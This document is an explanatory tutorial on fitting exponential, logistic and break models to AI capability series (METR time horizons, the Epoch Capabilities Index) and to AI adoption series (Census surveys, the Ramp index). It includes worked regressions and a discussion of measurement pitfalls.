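# Fitting and testing trend curves and structural breaks in AI capability and adoption data

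## What the data measure and what a trend claim says

People who track artificial intelligence plot how well the best systems perform, and how many firms or workers use them, over time. They then fit a curve to the points by choosing a formula with a few free constants and adjusting the constants until the formula passes as close to the points as it can. The fitted curve gives a growth rate, which analysts usually quote as a doubling time. They often also use the curve to claim that growth sped up at some date or will soon stop. "AI capability doubles every seven months" and "business adoption is levelling off" are both trend claims. Such claims are hard to judge without knowing what the points measure, what scale they are on and which curve the analyst chose.

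### Capability: time horizons and the ECI

Much of the argument about capability runs on a series from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced its unit, the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which an AI system has a stated chance of success, usually 50%. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from a three-second multiple-choice question to projects of eight hours and more. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks and had each AI model attempt them. For each model they then fitted a curve linking its chance of success, p, to the human task length, t:

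p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The constant β controls how fast the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β), as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out.

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are roughly a fifth of 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With these values, the formula gives the model an 88% chance of success on a half-hour task, 80% on a 64-minute task and 28% on a 16-hour task.

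The hours in a time horizon measure task difficulty, not how long the AI works. On tasks they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the AI has a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

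Then there is the matter of whom to time. When Kwa and colleagues looked at fixes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. The choice of human therefore moves the horizon a great deal. It matters much less for the trend: if every task length is too long by the same factor of five, every horizon is too long by five, and the doubling time does not change at all. (If the factor differs between short and long tasks, this comfort disappears.)

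The other main capability series is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from the research group Epoch AI. It exists because single benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of test questions, wear out quickly. A bad model and a terrible one both score 0%, a good one and an excellent one both score 100%, and only in between does the score separate them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, puts many benchmarks on one scale, so that two models can be compared even if they never sat the same test. The approach resembles item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who took different exams. Each model gets one capability number C, each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

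score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates models near that point. Epoch AI gives the example of ARC-AGI and WeirdML, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model that rises from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21), but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML (slope 0.08).

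Epoch AI fixes the scale of the ECI by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These numbers are arbitrary, so neither a level of 150 nor a slope in points per year means anything alone. Epoch AI does interpret a change in slope as faster or slower progress. When the index was launched, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. A straight line in the ECI therefore goes with exponential growth in time horizons, and taking the logarithm of the ECI before fitting a line would be a mistake.

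For both measures, analysts usually fit the trend to a frontier series, which consists of either the models that set a new best when released or the best score reached by any model up to each date. They leave out weaker models because those don't show how far the frontier has moved.

### Adoption: surveys and payments

Adoption data count users, and the count depends heavily on who answers. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) covers about 1.2 million businesses in six panels. Each panel reports once every 12 weeks for a year, which yields new data every two weeks, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) Data* (2022). Businesses report whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share answering yes was between 17% and 20%, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees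 Biggest AI Users* (2026). By December 2026, Goldman Sachs economists put the share at 25%, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026).

Surveys of workers give much higher numbers. TechRadar's *Is this the tipping point for AI at work?* (2026) reported that half of US employees in a February 2026 Gallup poll said they used AI at work, though only 13% used it daily.

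*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from the end of 2025, with estimates of 18%, 41% and 78%. The 18% is the share of firms using AI in the BTOS, the 41% is the share of the workforce using generative AI at work, and the 78% is the share of the workforce employed at firms that have adopted AI, whether or not the worker uses it. Most of the gap probably comes from firm size. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but 56.2% of employment. If all of them adopted AI and no other firm did, a survey that counts firms would correctly show adoption of under 1%, and one that weights firms by employment would correctly show 56%.

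Payment records don't depend on how respondents interpret a survey question. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, counts a firm as an adopter in any month the firm pays for an AI product or service. The Ramp AI Index covers more than 85,000 American businesses and stood at 55.9% in September 2026. It misses free tools and employees' personal accounts, which lowers the figure. It also covers only Ramp's customers, and Ramp (2025) accepted the criticism that these firms are more likely than others to adopt AI. So 55.9% is a poor estimate of adoption across all US businesses. The index may still track the direction of change well if Ramp's mix of customers stays about the same.

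### Logarithms and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. On an ordinary axis, the sequence 10, 20, 40, 80 curves upwards. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so each doubling takes up the same height and the points lie on a straight line. If y = A × e^(gt), then ln y = ln A + gt, which is a line with slope g. Analysts therefore often fit AI trends by taking logarithms and fitting a straight line, which they call a log-linear trend.

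The doubling time is ln 2 divided by g, or about 0.693/g. Two points are enough for a rough value. METR puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, at 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from 273 days later, at 320. The ratio is 5.33, which is 2.42 doublings, and 273 days divided by 2.42 is 113 days. A proper fit uses all the frontier models and doesn't hang on two of them. To turn a doubling time into a yearly multiple, divide 365 by it and raise 2 to that power. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives three doubling times, depending on where the fit starts:

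| Models released from | Doubling time | Doublings per year | Yearly multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 1.86 | 3.6 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 2.79 | 6.9 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 4.10 | 17 |

The last column spreads out much faster than the second, because halving a doubling time squares the yearly multiple. Rounding the doubling time also changes the multiple. METR describes 196 days as seven months, and *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, converts seven months to a yearly multiple of 3.3. Seven calendar months are about 213 days, though, and using 196 days gives a multiple of 3.6.

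### Three curves

The exponential is the simplest of the three shapes that come up again and again. With t now standing for calendar time, they are:

- Exponential: y = A × e^(gt). The growth rate is g and never changes.
- Logistic: y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))). This is an S-shaped curve, also called a sigmoid, with a ceiling K and an inflection point at date m, when y has reached half the ceiling. The growth rate starts near r and shrinks to zero as y nears K.
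- Hyperbolic: y = B / (c − t). The growth rate is 1/(c − t), which rises without limit, and y reaches infinity at date c.

If adoption follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% and doubles about once a year while it is very low, it grows by 17 percentage points a year as it passes 50%, its fastest pace, and by 6 points a year as it passes 90%. On a hyperbola whose final date is four years away, the next doubling takes two years, the second one year, and the third six months.

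An adoption share cannot grow exponentially for long because it cannot exceed 100%. Allen reports that the BTOS share grew by 68%, or 3.9 percentage points, in the year to September 2025, which implies a rise from about 5.7% to 9.6%. At that growth rate, every firm in the country would use AI by early 2030. A time horizon, by contrast, has no obvious ceiling. METR does not fit a logistic curve to its horizons because it has seen no sign of the growth slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

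METR fits a logistic curve against task length to find each model's horizon, then fits an exponential to those horizons against release date. The logistic curve's S-shape has no bearing on whether horizons will reach a ceiling.

### Slowdown, plateau, level shift, change of slope

A structural break is a date when the constants of a trend change. Suppose a time horizon, measured every six months, has been 10, 20, 40 and 80 minutes. Here are five ways it could continue. The slope ratio is the slope on the log scale after the fourth value divided by the slope before it. For the level shift, this ratio excludes the jump itself.

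| What happens next | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | Doubling time | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 160 | 320 | 640 | 1,280 | 6 months | 1 |
| Slowdown | 113 | 160 | 226 | 320 | 12 months | 0.5 |
| Plateau | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | none | 0 |
| Level shift | 320 | 640 | 1,280 | 2,560 | 6 months | 1 |
| Steeper slope | 320 | 1,280 | 5,120 | 20,480 | 3 months | 2 |

A slowdown and a plateau are both changes of slope, but after a slowdown the quantity still reaches the levels it was heading for, only later. A level shift is a one-off jump after which the old growth rate resumes. The fifth value is 320 in both of the last two rows, so we cannot tell from one surprisingly capable new model whether progress has jumped once or sped up permanently. Measurement error makes this even harder. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, about two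 doublings, which is as wide as the full range of the fifth column, from 80 to 320.

A change in measurement can also cause a level shift. In November 2025 the Census Bureau, which had been asking firms about their use of AI "in producing goods or services", began asking about its use in any business function. Allen found that reported adoption in manufacturing was 159% higher in the new series than in the old one. Few factories could have adopted AI in that fortnight, so the new question probably explains most of the increase.

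Whether growth has slowed also depends on the scale. The series 10, 20, 30, 40 rises by the same amount at each step, which is steady progress in percentage points, but its growth rate falls from 100% to 50% to 33%, so each doubling takes longer.

The Ramp AI Index gained 0.40 points in August 2026 and 0.62 in September, and Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, wrote in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* that it felt like the top of the S-curve. Kharazian then reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) that the index gained 1 point in October, reaching 56.8%. That matched its average monthly gain over the year to September. The two weak months were at most a slowdown, since a plateau would require gains to fall to about zero and stay there.

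### Three separate questions

People who argue about AI trends often conflate three questions, although answering one does not settle the others. The questions are which curve best describes the past, whether the past contains a break, and what comes next.

METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons of models from early 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. That doesn't settle whether one exponential covers the whole period, and Kwa and colleagues themselves thought the trend might have accelerated in 2024. They made a separate claim about the future by extrapolating to a horizon of one working month (167 hours), which gave a date between late 2028 and early 2031.

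That date depends heavily on whether the trend has broken. From Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, 167 hours is just under five doublings away. If each doubling takes 196 days, the frontier reaches 167 hours in July 2028. At 131 days per doubling it gets there in September 2027, and at 89 days in February 2027. All three dates assume that growth is exponential and continues at the chosen rate, which no fit to past data can guarantee. They will also be hard to check, since METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

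## Preparing a series before fitting anything

Before fitting a curve, an analyst chooses a vertical scale and a rule for which models to include. They may also join scores from two versions of a test, or keep scores at the edge of what the test can measure. Any of these choices can make a steady trend appear to bend or hide a real bend.

### The vertical scale

The ECI of the best models rises roughly in a straight line when plotted against release date, while METR's time horizons, plotted in minutes, curve sharply upwards. The charts show nearly the same trend, though the first suggests steady progress and the second an explosion. At the launch ratio of five ECI points per doubling of the horizon, the horizon is roughly proportional to 2^(ECI/5). The 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 then correspond to four doublings, or a horizon 16 times as long. Taking logarithms of the horizons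 gives a roughly straight line, and exponentiating the ECI gives a similar upward curve. More data of the same kind won't settle which scale shows the true shape of progress.

To settle that, we would need a scale on which equal steps stand for equal amounts of capability. Minutes do badly by this standard. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, at 719. If every minute stood for the same amount of capability, this one upgrade would have added more (399 minutes) than all earlier progress combined (320 minutes). The ECI's problem is that the size of its steps comes from the S-shaped formula that links capability to benchmark scores, and a different S-shape could space the same models differently.

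The exponential growth in horizons may also reflect how people's completion times scale more than how AI improves. The time people need seems to rise very steeply as tasks get harder for them. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's maintainers to fix its code, but few people would say the maintainers were 5 to 18 times as able. If human time is exponential in difficulty, an AI that improves by the same amount every year will show exponentially growing horizons.

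The reply is that human time, unlike ECI points, has a meaning outside the test, because employers pay for labour by the hour. In its January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR defends the time horizon as an intuitive measure of AI capability compared to humans. METR puts most weight on the slope over several orders of magnitude and little on any one model's figure. It also concedes that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. An AI that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes more work.

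I think both points are right, so an exponential trend in time horizons is a finding about the length of tasks, and extending it to capability in general requires further argument.

Even on a logarithmic axis, a steady slope means steady progress only if each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. METR's curve assumes that it does. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They fitted

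log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

where α is the system's ability, t is the human time and β is a slope that all systems share. The straight-line version sets f(x) = x. Nguyen and Fithian instead made f a spline, a smooth curve built from joined pieces, and required only that difficulty never falls as human time rises. All 26 systems share one f, which therefore converts human time into difficulty.

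The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that stretch, a task that takes people ten times as long is hardly any harder for an AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

A more flexible curve will always fit its own data more closely, so the fair test is on tasks left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 families of similar tasks into five parts. They fitted the model to four parts, predicted results on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. Keeping each family whole matters because a near-copy of a test task among the fitted tasks would make the test task too easy to predict. Both versions of the spline model they tried predicted better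 than the straight line on all 12 combinations of score and weighting. The gain comes mostly from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual systems it is too small to distinguish from zero.

The second version also accounts for similarity between repeated runs of the same task. If runs were independent, the straight-line model would predict that about 60% of the sets of runs end in all successes or all failures, but 83% did. Eight runs of one task therefore provide much less information than single runs of eight different tasks.

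An invented example shows how a flat stretch affects a trend. Suppose ability rises by one unit every four months, and each doubling of human time adds one unit of difficulty outside the 2-to-30-minute band but only a quarter of a unit inside it. The horizon then doubles every four months outside the band and every month inside it, even though ability rises at a constant rate. The real frontier crossed this band around the time of the 2024 acceleration that Kwa and colleagues suspected. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 40 minutes for o1, from December 2024.

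METR's published horizons may largely escape this distortion. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the abilities α directly and rescaled them, the points almost coincided with METR's horizons on the log scale (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). Their own horizons matched METR's less well. METR's chart may therefore be closer to a chart of ability labelled in minutes, which would make it safer for comparing slopes but less safe for reading off what a "15-minute" model can do. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself, and their fit does not use release dates.

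### Which models count

A series that includes only record-setting models will contain too many lucky scores. METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, which makes the standard error about half a doubling. If several equally capable models come out and their errors are independent, the best score will on average be about 0.5 doublings too high with four models and about 0.8 with ten. So if the industry goes from four releases a year to ten, the record will rise by about a quarter of a doubling even if the models are no more capable. The real effect is smaller, since all models attempt the same tasks and share some of the error.

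The rule also draws finer distinctions than the data support. It keeps a model 1% above the record and drops one 1% below it, but according to METR's note, there is little sense in caring whether a model is just below the frontier or 10% above it. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* gives the example of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose intervals overlap substantially even though Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better. Over several years the trend is much larger than such errors, but over a few months it may not be.

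Fitting the best score to date on each day stops a burst of small upgrades from dominating the fit, but it also counts days without a new record as data points. Suppose records of 10, 20, 40 and 80 minutes arrive at months 0, 4, 8 and 12, and the analyst fits the trend at month 18, before the next record. A line through the logarithms of the four records gives a doubling time of 4 months. A line through the logarithms of the daily values gives 4.7 months, because the last six months are flat. The daily series also has more than 500 points but only four measurements, so standard errors that treat the days as independent will be far too small.

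A curve fitted to every notable release, whether or not it set a record, measures the trend in the average release rather than the frontier. Suppose the frontier doubles three times in a year, while small, cheap models two doublings behind it grow from none of the releases to half. The average release then gains only two doublings, so its doubling time is six months, compared with four for the frontier. Anyone who took six months as the frontier's doubling time would wrongly conclude that the frontier had slowed.

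Gaps in coverage also create errors. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, and its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a measured horizon. If a missing model held the record, the series stays too low until METR measures a later one, then jumps. This creates a false slowdown followed by a false acceleration.

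Mixing internal-use dates with release dates can distort a trend, because companies run models internally before releasing them. Suppose records double every four months by release date, and an analyst dates the newest model by the company's first use of it, two months before release. The last doubling then appears to take two months instead of four, and the slope appears to have doubled. Using the same type of date for every model avoids this error.

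Leaving out internal models can also make a change of slope look like a level shift. The blogger thezvi discusses METR's investigation of progress at Anthropic in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at its old pace. But thezvi argues that this explanation fails once the internal models are included, and the estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7 times to about 1.9.

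### Changes of instrument

In January 2026 METR replaced its task suite, Time Horizon 1.0, with version 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time of the time horizon fell from 165 days to 131, which is equivalent to yearly growth rising from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89, and yearly growth rose from 10-fold to 17-fold.

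No AI model had changed. The new suite gave lower horizons to old models and higher ones to recent models, as METR's figures show:

| Model | Suite 1.0, minutes | Suite 1.1, minutes | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −0.63 |
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −1.24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +0.10 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +0.23 |
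| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +0.15 |

Between the 1106 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, there were 5.1 doublings on the old suite and 6.5 on the new one. Because the release dates are the same, the growth rate implied by the new suite is 27% higher.

The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because both long-run trends start from the same three points. METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so it reused their old horizons. It re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available.

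The confidence intervals for the two post-2023 figures overlap (129 to 211 days on the old suite, 107 to 161 on the new), but this is weak evidence that the suites measure the same trend. The intervals allow for drawing an entirely new set of tasks, while the two suites share 155 tasks, some of them revised. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and that the new suite therefore measures a slightly different trend.

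The forum post *METR Time Horizons* treated the faster estimates as the most relevant news in the update and put current growth at about tenfold a year. The old suite already gave tenfold growth for models since 2024, so the comparison between suites adds nothing to any evidence for an acceleration in 2024.

When a test changes, analysts usually take the models with scores on both versions, calculate the average ratio and rescale the old series by it. This works if the change multiplies every score by the same factor. It would fail here because the new suite lowered the scores of weak models and raised those of strong ones, and no single factor can correct for both. (The Census Bureau's new question about AI use is closer to the simple case, with a jump at one date.) It is safer to fit each version separately or to use only models that have scores on the new one.

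METR also changed the software that runs the tests, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To separate the effect of the new software from that of the new tasks, it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. GPT-4o's estimate fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. These changes are sizeable for single models but have no consistent direction, and METR concluded that the software explains a relatively small share of the revisions.

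Task lengths are also part of the instrument. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in suite 1.1, and it estimated the lengths of the rest. In its note on limitations, METR relays a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that it could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025 if its estimates for long tasks are systematically off. Suppose the true horizon goes from one hour to four in eight months, doubling every four months. If the long tasks actually take half as long as estimated, the measured horizon goes from one hour to eight, doubling every 2.7 months. The measured slope is then 1.5 times as steep as the true one, and the error appears only once models reach the long tasks.

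### Ceilings

A test saturates when the best models solve nearly everything in it. On an ordinary benchmark, saturation looks like a plateau. For example, ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21 on Epoch AI's scale. As a model's capability rises from 150 to 160 and then 170, the formula predicts scores of 72%, 96% and 99%. The second 10-point rise in capability increases the score much less than the first.

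The same thing happens in real scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test from 2020. Lee reports that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so the practical ceiling is about 93.5%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025, which left them 7.1, 4.8 and 3.3 points below that ceiling. The gains shrank, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each closed about a third of the gap left by the model before. The scores therefore don't show a plateau in capability, and since the differences are small enough to be noise, they don't prove steady progress either.

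As a model nears the ceiling of a task suite, the upper bound on its time horizon becomes poorly constrained. Unlike a benchmark score, the estimate can keep rising, because the fitted curve can place a horizon beyond the longest task. The longest tasks in suite 1.1 take people about 30 hours, and METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20. Going from 8 to 20 hours is 1.3 doublings, or nearly four months of progress at 89 days per doubling.

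METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it put at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

Errors near the ceiling can bias the trend as well as blur it, because several of them push estimates upwards, as METR's note on modelling assumptions explains. One such error comes from failures on easy tasks. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve shallower. With few hard tasks to hold down the other end, a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record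 was now strictly better.

Errors in task length bias the horizon in the same direction. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its own estimates within a factor of four. The longest labels tend to be overestimates, so a model that solves those tasks gets credit for longer work than it did. To gauge the effect, METR added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizon grew, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This correction lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. It is very uncertain, since adding the same amount of noise sometimes changed nothing and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. For models before Claude Opus 4.5, the correction made no substantial difference.

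An upward bias that affects only the newest models creates a false acceleration. Suppose there are five records, four months apart, and the true time horizon doubles each time. If only the last reported horizon is wrong and should be 36% lower, it is 0.64 doublings too high, and a line fitted through all five records gives a doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 4. Comparing only the last step with the one before gives a slope ratio of 1.64 instead of 1. The rise in early 2026 may still be real, but the argument for a recent break rests mostly on the newest points, which are the worst measured.

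The horizon estimate also depends on which tasks are in the suite. Without the publicly available tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon drops by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models' horizons change by 5 to 10%. Nearly all of the difference comes from a handful of machine-learning optimisation problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

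Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, correctly objects that the suite is exhausted only at the 50% success level and that plenty of headroom remains at 80%. An 80% series can be a useful check, but METR estimates both horizons from the same two-parameter curve, so they are not independent measurements. Reasonable alternative curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

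Longer tasks are the better remedy, and METR now has them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new evaluations on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks with far longer estimated human times than those in the old suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports second-hand that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

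That is about 110 days. Because the instrument has changed again, this figure is not sound evidence of a slowdown from the 89 days since 2024 on suite 1.1, or of a speed-up from the 131 days since 2023. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the nearly straight relation between human time and difficulty may not hold for longer tasks. A new flat stretch in that relation beyond 30 hours would make horizons grow rapidly, and a steep one would make them stall.

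### Checklist before fitting

- Choose the scale before looking at the shape. Take logarithms of time horizons, leave the ECI as it is, and state what an equal step on the axis means.
- Write down the rule for including models and use one kind of date throughout. Then repeat the fit under another reasonable rule.
- Mark every change of tasks, software or question wording. Rescale an old series only if models with both scores moved by about the same factor.
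- Count the separate tasks behind the newest points, and check how many of them have timed human lengths.
- Flag every score near a floor or ceiling and refit without it. If the bend disappears, the data do not yet support a claim about a break.

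## Fitting an exponential trend and stating its uncertainty

Once the scale, models and task suite are chosen, fitting the trend takes a few lines of arithmetic. Estimating how far off the resulting doubling time could be is harder.

### Six models by hand

The usual method is to take the logarithm of each time horizon and then fit a straight line by least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared vertical distances from the points to the line. In raw minutes, a 30-minute gap between the curve and a point would count the same for a model at 320 minutes as for one at 3.5, and the early models would hardly affect the curve. On a log scale the gaps are ratios, which suits time horizons because METR's measurement error is about a factor of two at any length. Using this method, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 212 days for models from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of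 171 to 249 days.

Here is the same fit for six models on METR's suite 1.1. Base-2 logarithms are convenient because each unit is one doubling. A residual is the actual value minus the fitted value.

| Model | Days since 14 March 2023 | Horizon, minutes | Log₂ | Fitted, minutes | Residual, doublings | Doubling time without this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0 | 3.5 | 1.81 | 2.1 | +0.74 | 112 days |
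| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 237 | 3.6 | 1.85 | 7.0 | −0.95 | 151 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 713 | 60 | 5.91 | 78 | −0.37 | 136 days |
| o3 | 764 | 121 | 6.92 | 100 | +0.27 | 138 days |
| GPT-5 | 877 | 214 | 7.74 | 178 | +0.27 | 140 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 986 | 320 | 8.32 | 309 | +0.05 | 138 days |

Write x for the days and y for the log₂ horizons. Their means are x̄ = 596.2 and ȳ = 5.424, and the slope is

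b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)² = 5,528 / 757,071 = 0.00730 doublings per day

The doubling time is 1/b, or 137 days, close to the 131 that METR gets from all its models since 2023. (With natural logarithms the slope is 0.00506 and the doubling time is ln 2 divided by that, again 137.)

If the residuals are positive at both ends and negative in the middle, growth has probably sped up, and the reverse pattern suggests that it slowed. These six residuals don't show a clear bend, since the newest model sits almost on the line. The largest residuals are for the two GPT-4 versions, which have nearly the same horizon although they came out eight months apart.

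The typical residual, s, is √(1.735/4) = 0.66 doublings, or a factor of 1.6, where 1.735 is the sum of squared residuals and 4 is n − 2. Dividing s by √757,071 gives the standard error of the slope, 0.00076. With four degrees of freedom, a 95% interval for the slope extends 2.78 standard errors each way, so the 95% interval for the doubling time is 106 to 192 days. The doubling-time interval is lopsided because the doubling time is the inverse of the slope.

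The last column of the table shows how much the doubling time depends on each model. Dropping any of the four 2025 models changes it by three days at most. Dropping the first GPT-4 shortens it to 112 days, and dropping the second lengthens it to 151. Points far from the mean date have more influence on the slope, and this small set has no models between November 2023 and February 2025 to stabilize the fit. A doubling time estimated from a handful of models should always be reported with this check.

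### A high R-squared proves little

R-squared, the share of the variation in y that the line accounts for, is 0.96 here. This is weaker support for the trend than it might seem, because the horizons span a factor of about 90, and any line that rises at roughly the right rate will account for most of the variation. The same fit is consistent with doubling times from 106 to 192 days.

Two unrelated series can produce a high R-squared just because both rise over time. Reed College's *Regression with Stationary Time Series* regresses attendance at American League baseball games on US GDP per head and gets an R-squared of 0.939, because both series rose for decades. When it uses the yearly changes in both series instead, R-squared falls to 0.005.

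Regressing a series on time can give a sizeable R-squared even when the series has no trend. In a random walk, each value equals the last one plus a random step, so the series wanders without any preferred direction. Nelson and Kang found in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* that regressing such a series on time gives an R-squared of about 0.44, however long the series is. Standard tests for a trend are also strongly biased towards finding one in such a series. The frontier of AI capability has plainly risen, but R-squared doesn't show whether the growth rate is constant or how precisely we know it.

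### Errors that models share

The interval of 106 to 192 days rests on the assumption that the residuals are independent, which may be false. If several companies adopt the same training method within a few months, their models will all land above the trend line, and four such models carry less information than four unrelated ones. In a long series where neighbouring residuals have a correlation of ρ, the usual standard error is too small by a factor of about √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), which is 1.7 at ρ = 0.5. Six points are far too few to estimate ρ, so the textbook interval is best treated as the minimum uncertainty.

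Random measurement errors in the horizons also make the slope less precise, though they don't bias it if they are unrelated to release date. METR's 95% interval for the first GPT-4's horizon runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. Moving that model from the bottom of the range to the top raises the six-model doubling time from 122 to 153 days.

Errors common to all models are less harmful. Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in how hard they are for AI, so a suite that happens to contain easy ones overstates every model's horizon. If it overstates them all by the same factor, the slope doesn't change, just as it doesn't when all the human times are too long by one factor. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in any single model's horizon. But the errors cancel only partly, because GPT-4's horizon depends mostly on tasks of a few minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's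 on tasks of several hours, and whether the short tasks happen to be easy for AI is only weakly related to whether the long ones are.

METR gets its intervals from a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. Kwa and colleagues built each of 10,000 artificial datasets by drawing task families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then individual runs of each task. They recomputed the horizons and the trend for each dataset and took the range that held the middle 95% of the doubling times. They drew families first because models tend to succeed or fail on similar tasks together, so drawing single tasks would overstate how much information the data contain. A bootstrap of a trend should use the same drawn tasks for every model, since separate draws would remove the errors that the models share.

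The bootstrap therefore covers luck in the choice of tasks, which METR considers the main source of uncertainty, and luck in the runs. It leaves out:

- which models are in the series;
- errors in the human task lengths;
- the choice of curve linking success to task length;
- any future change in the growth rate.

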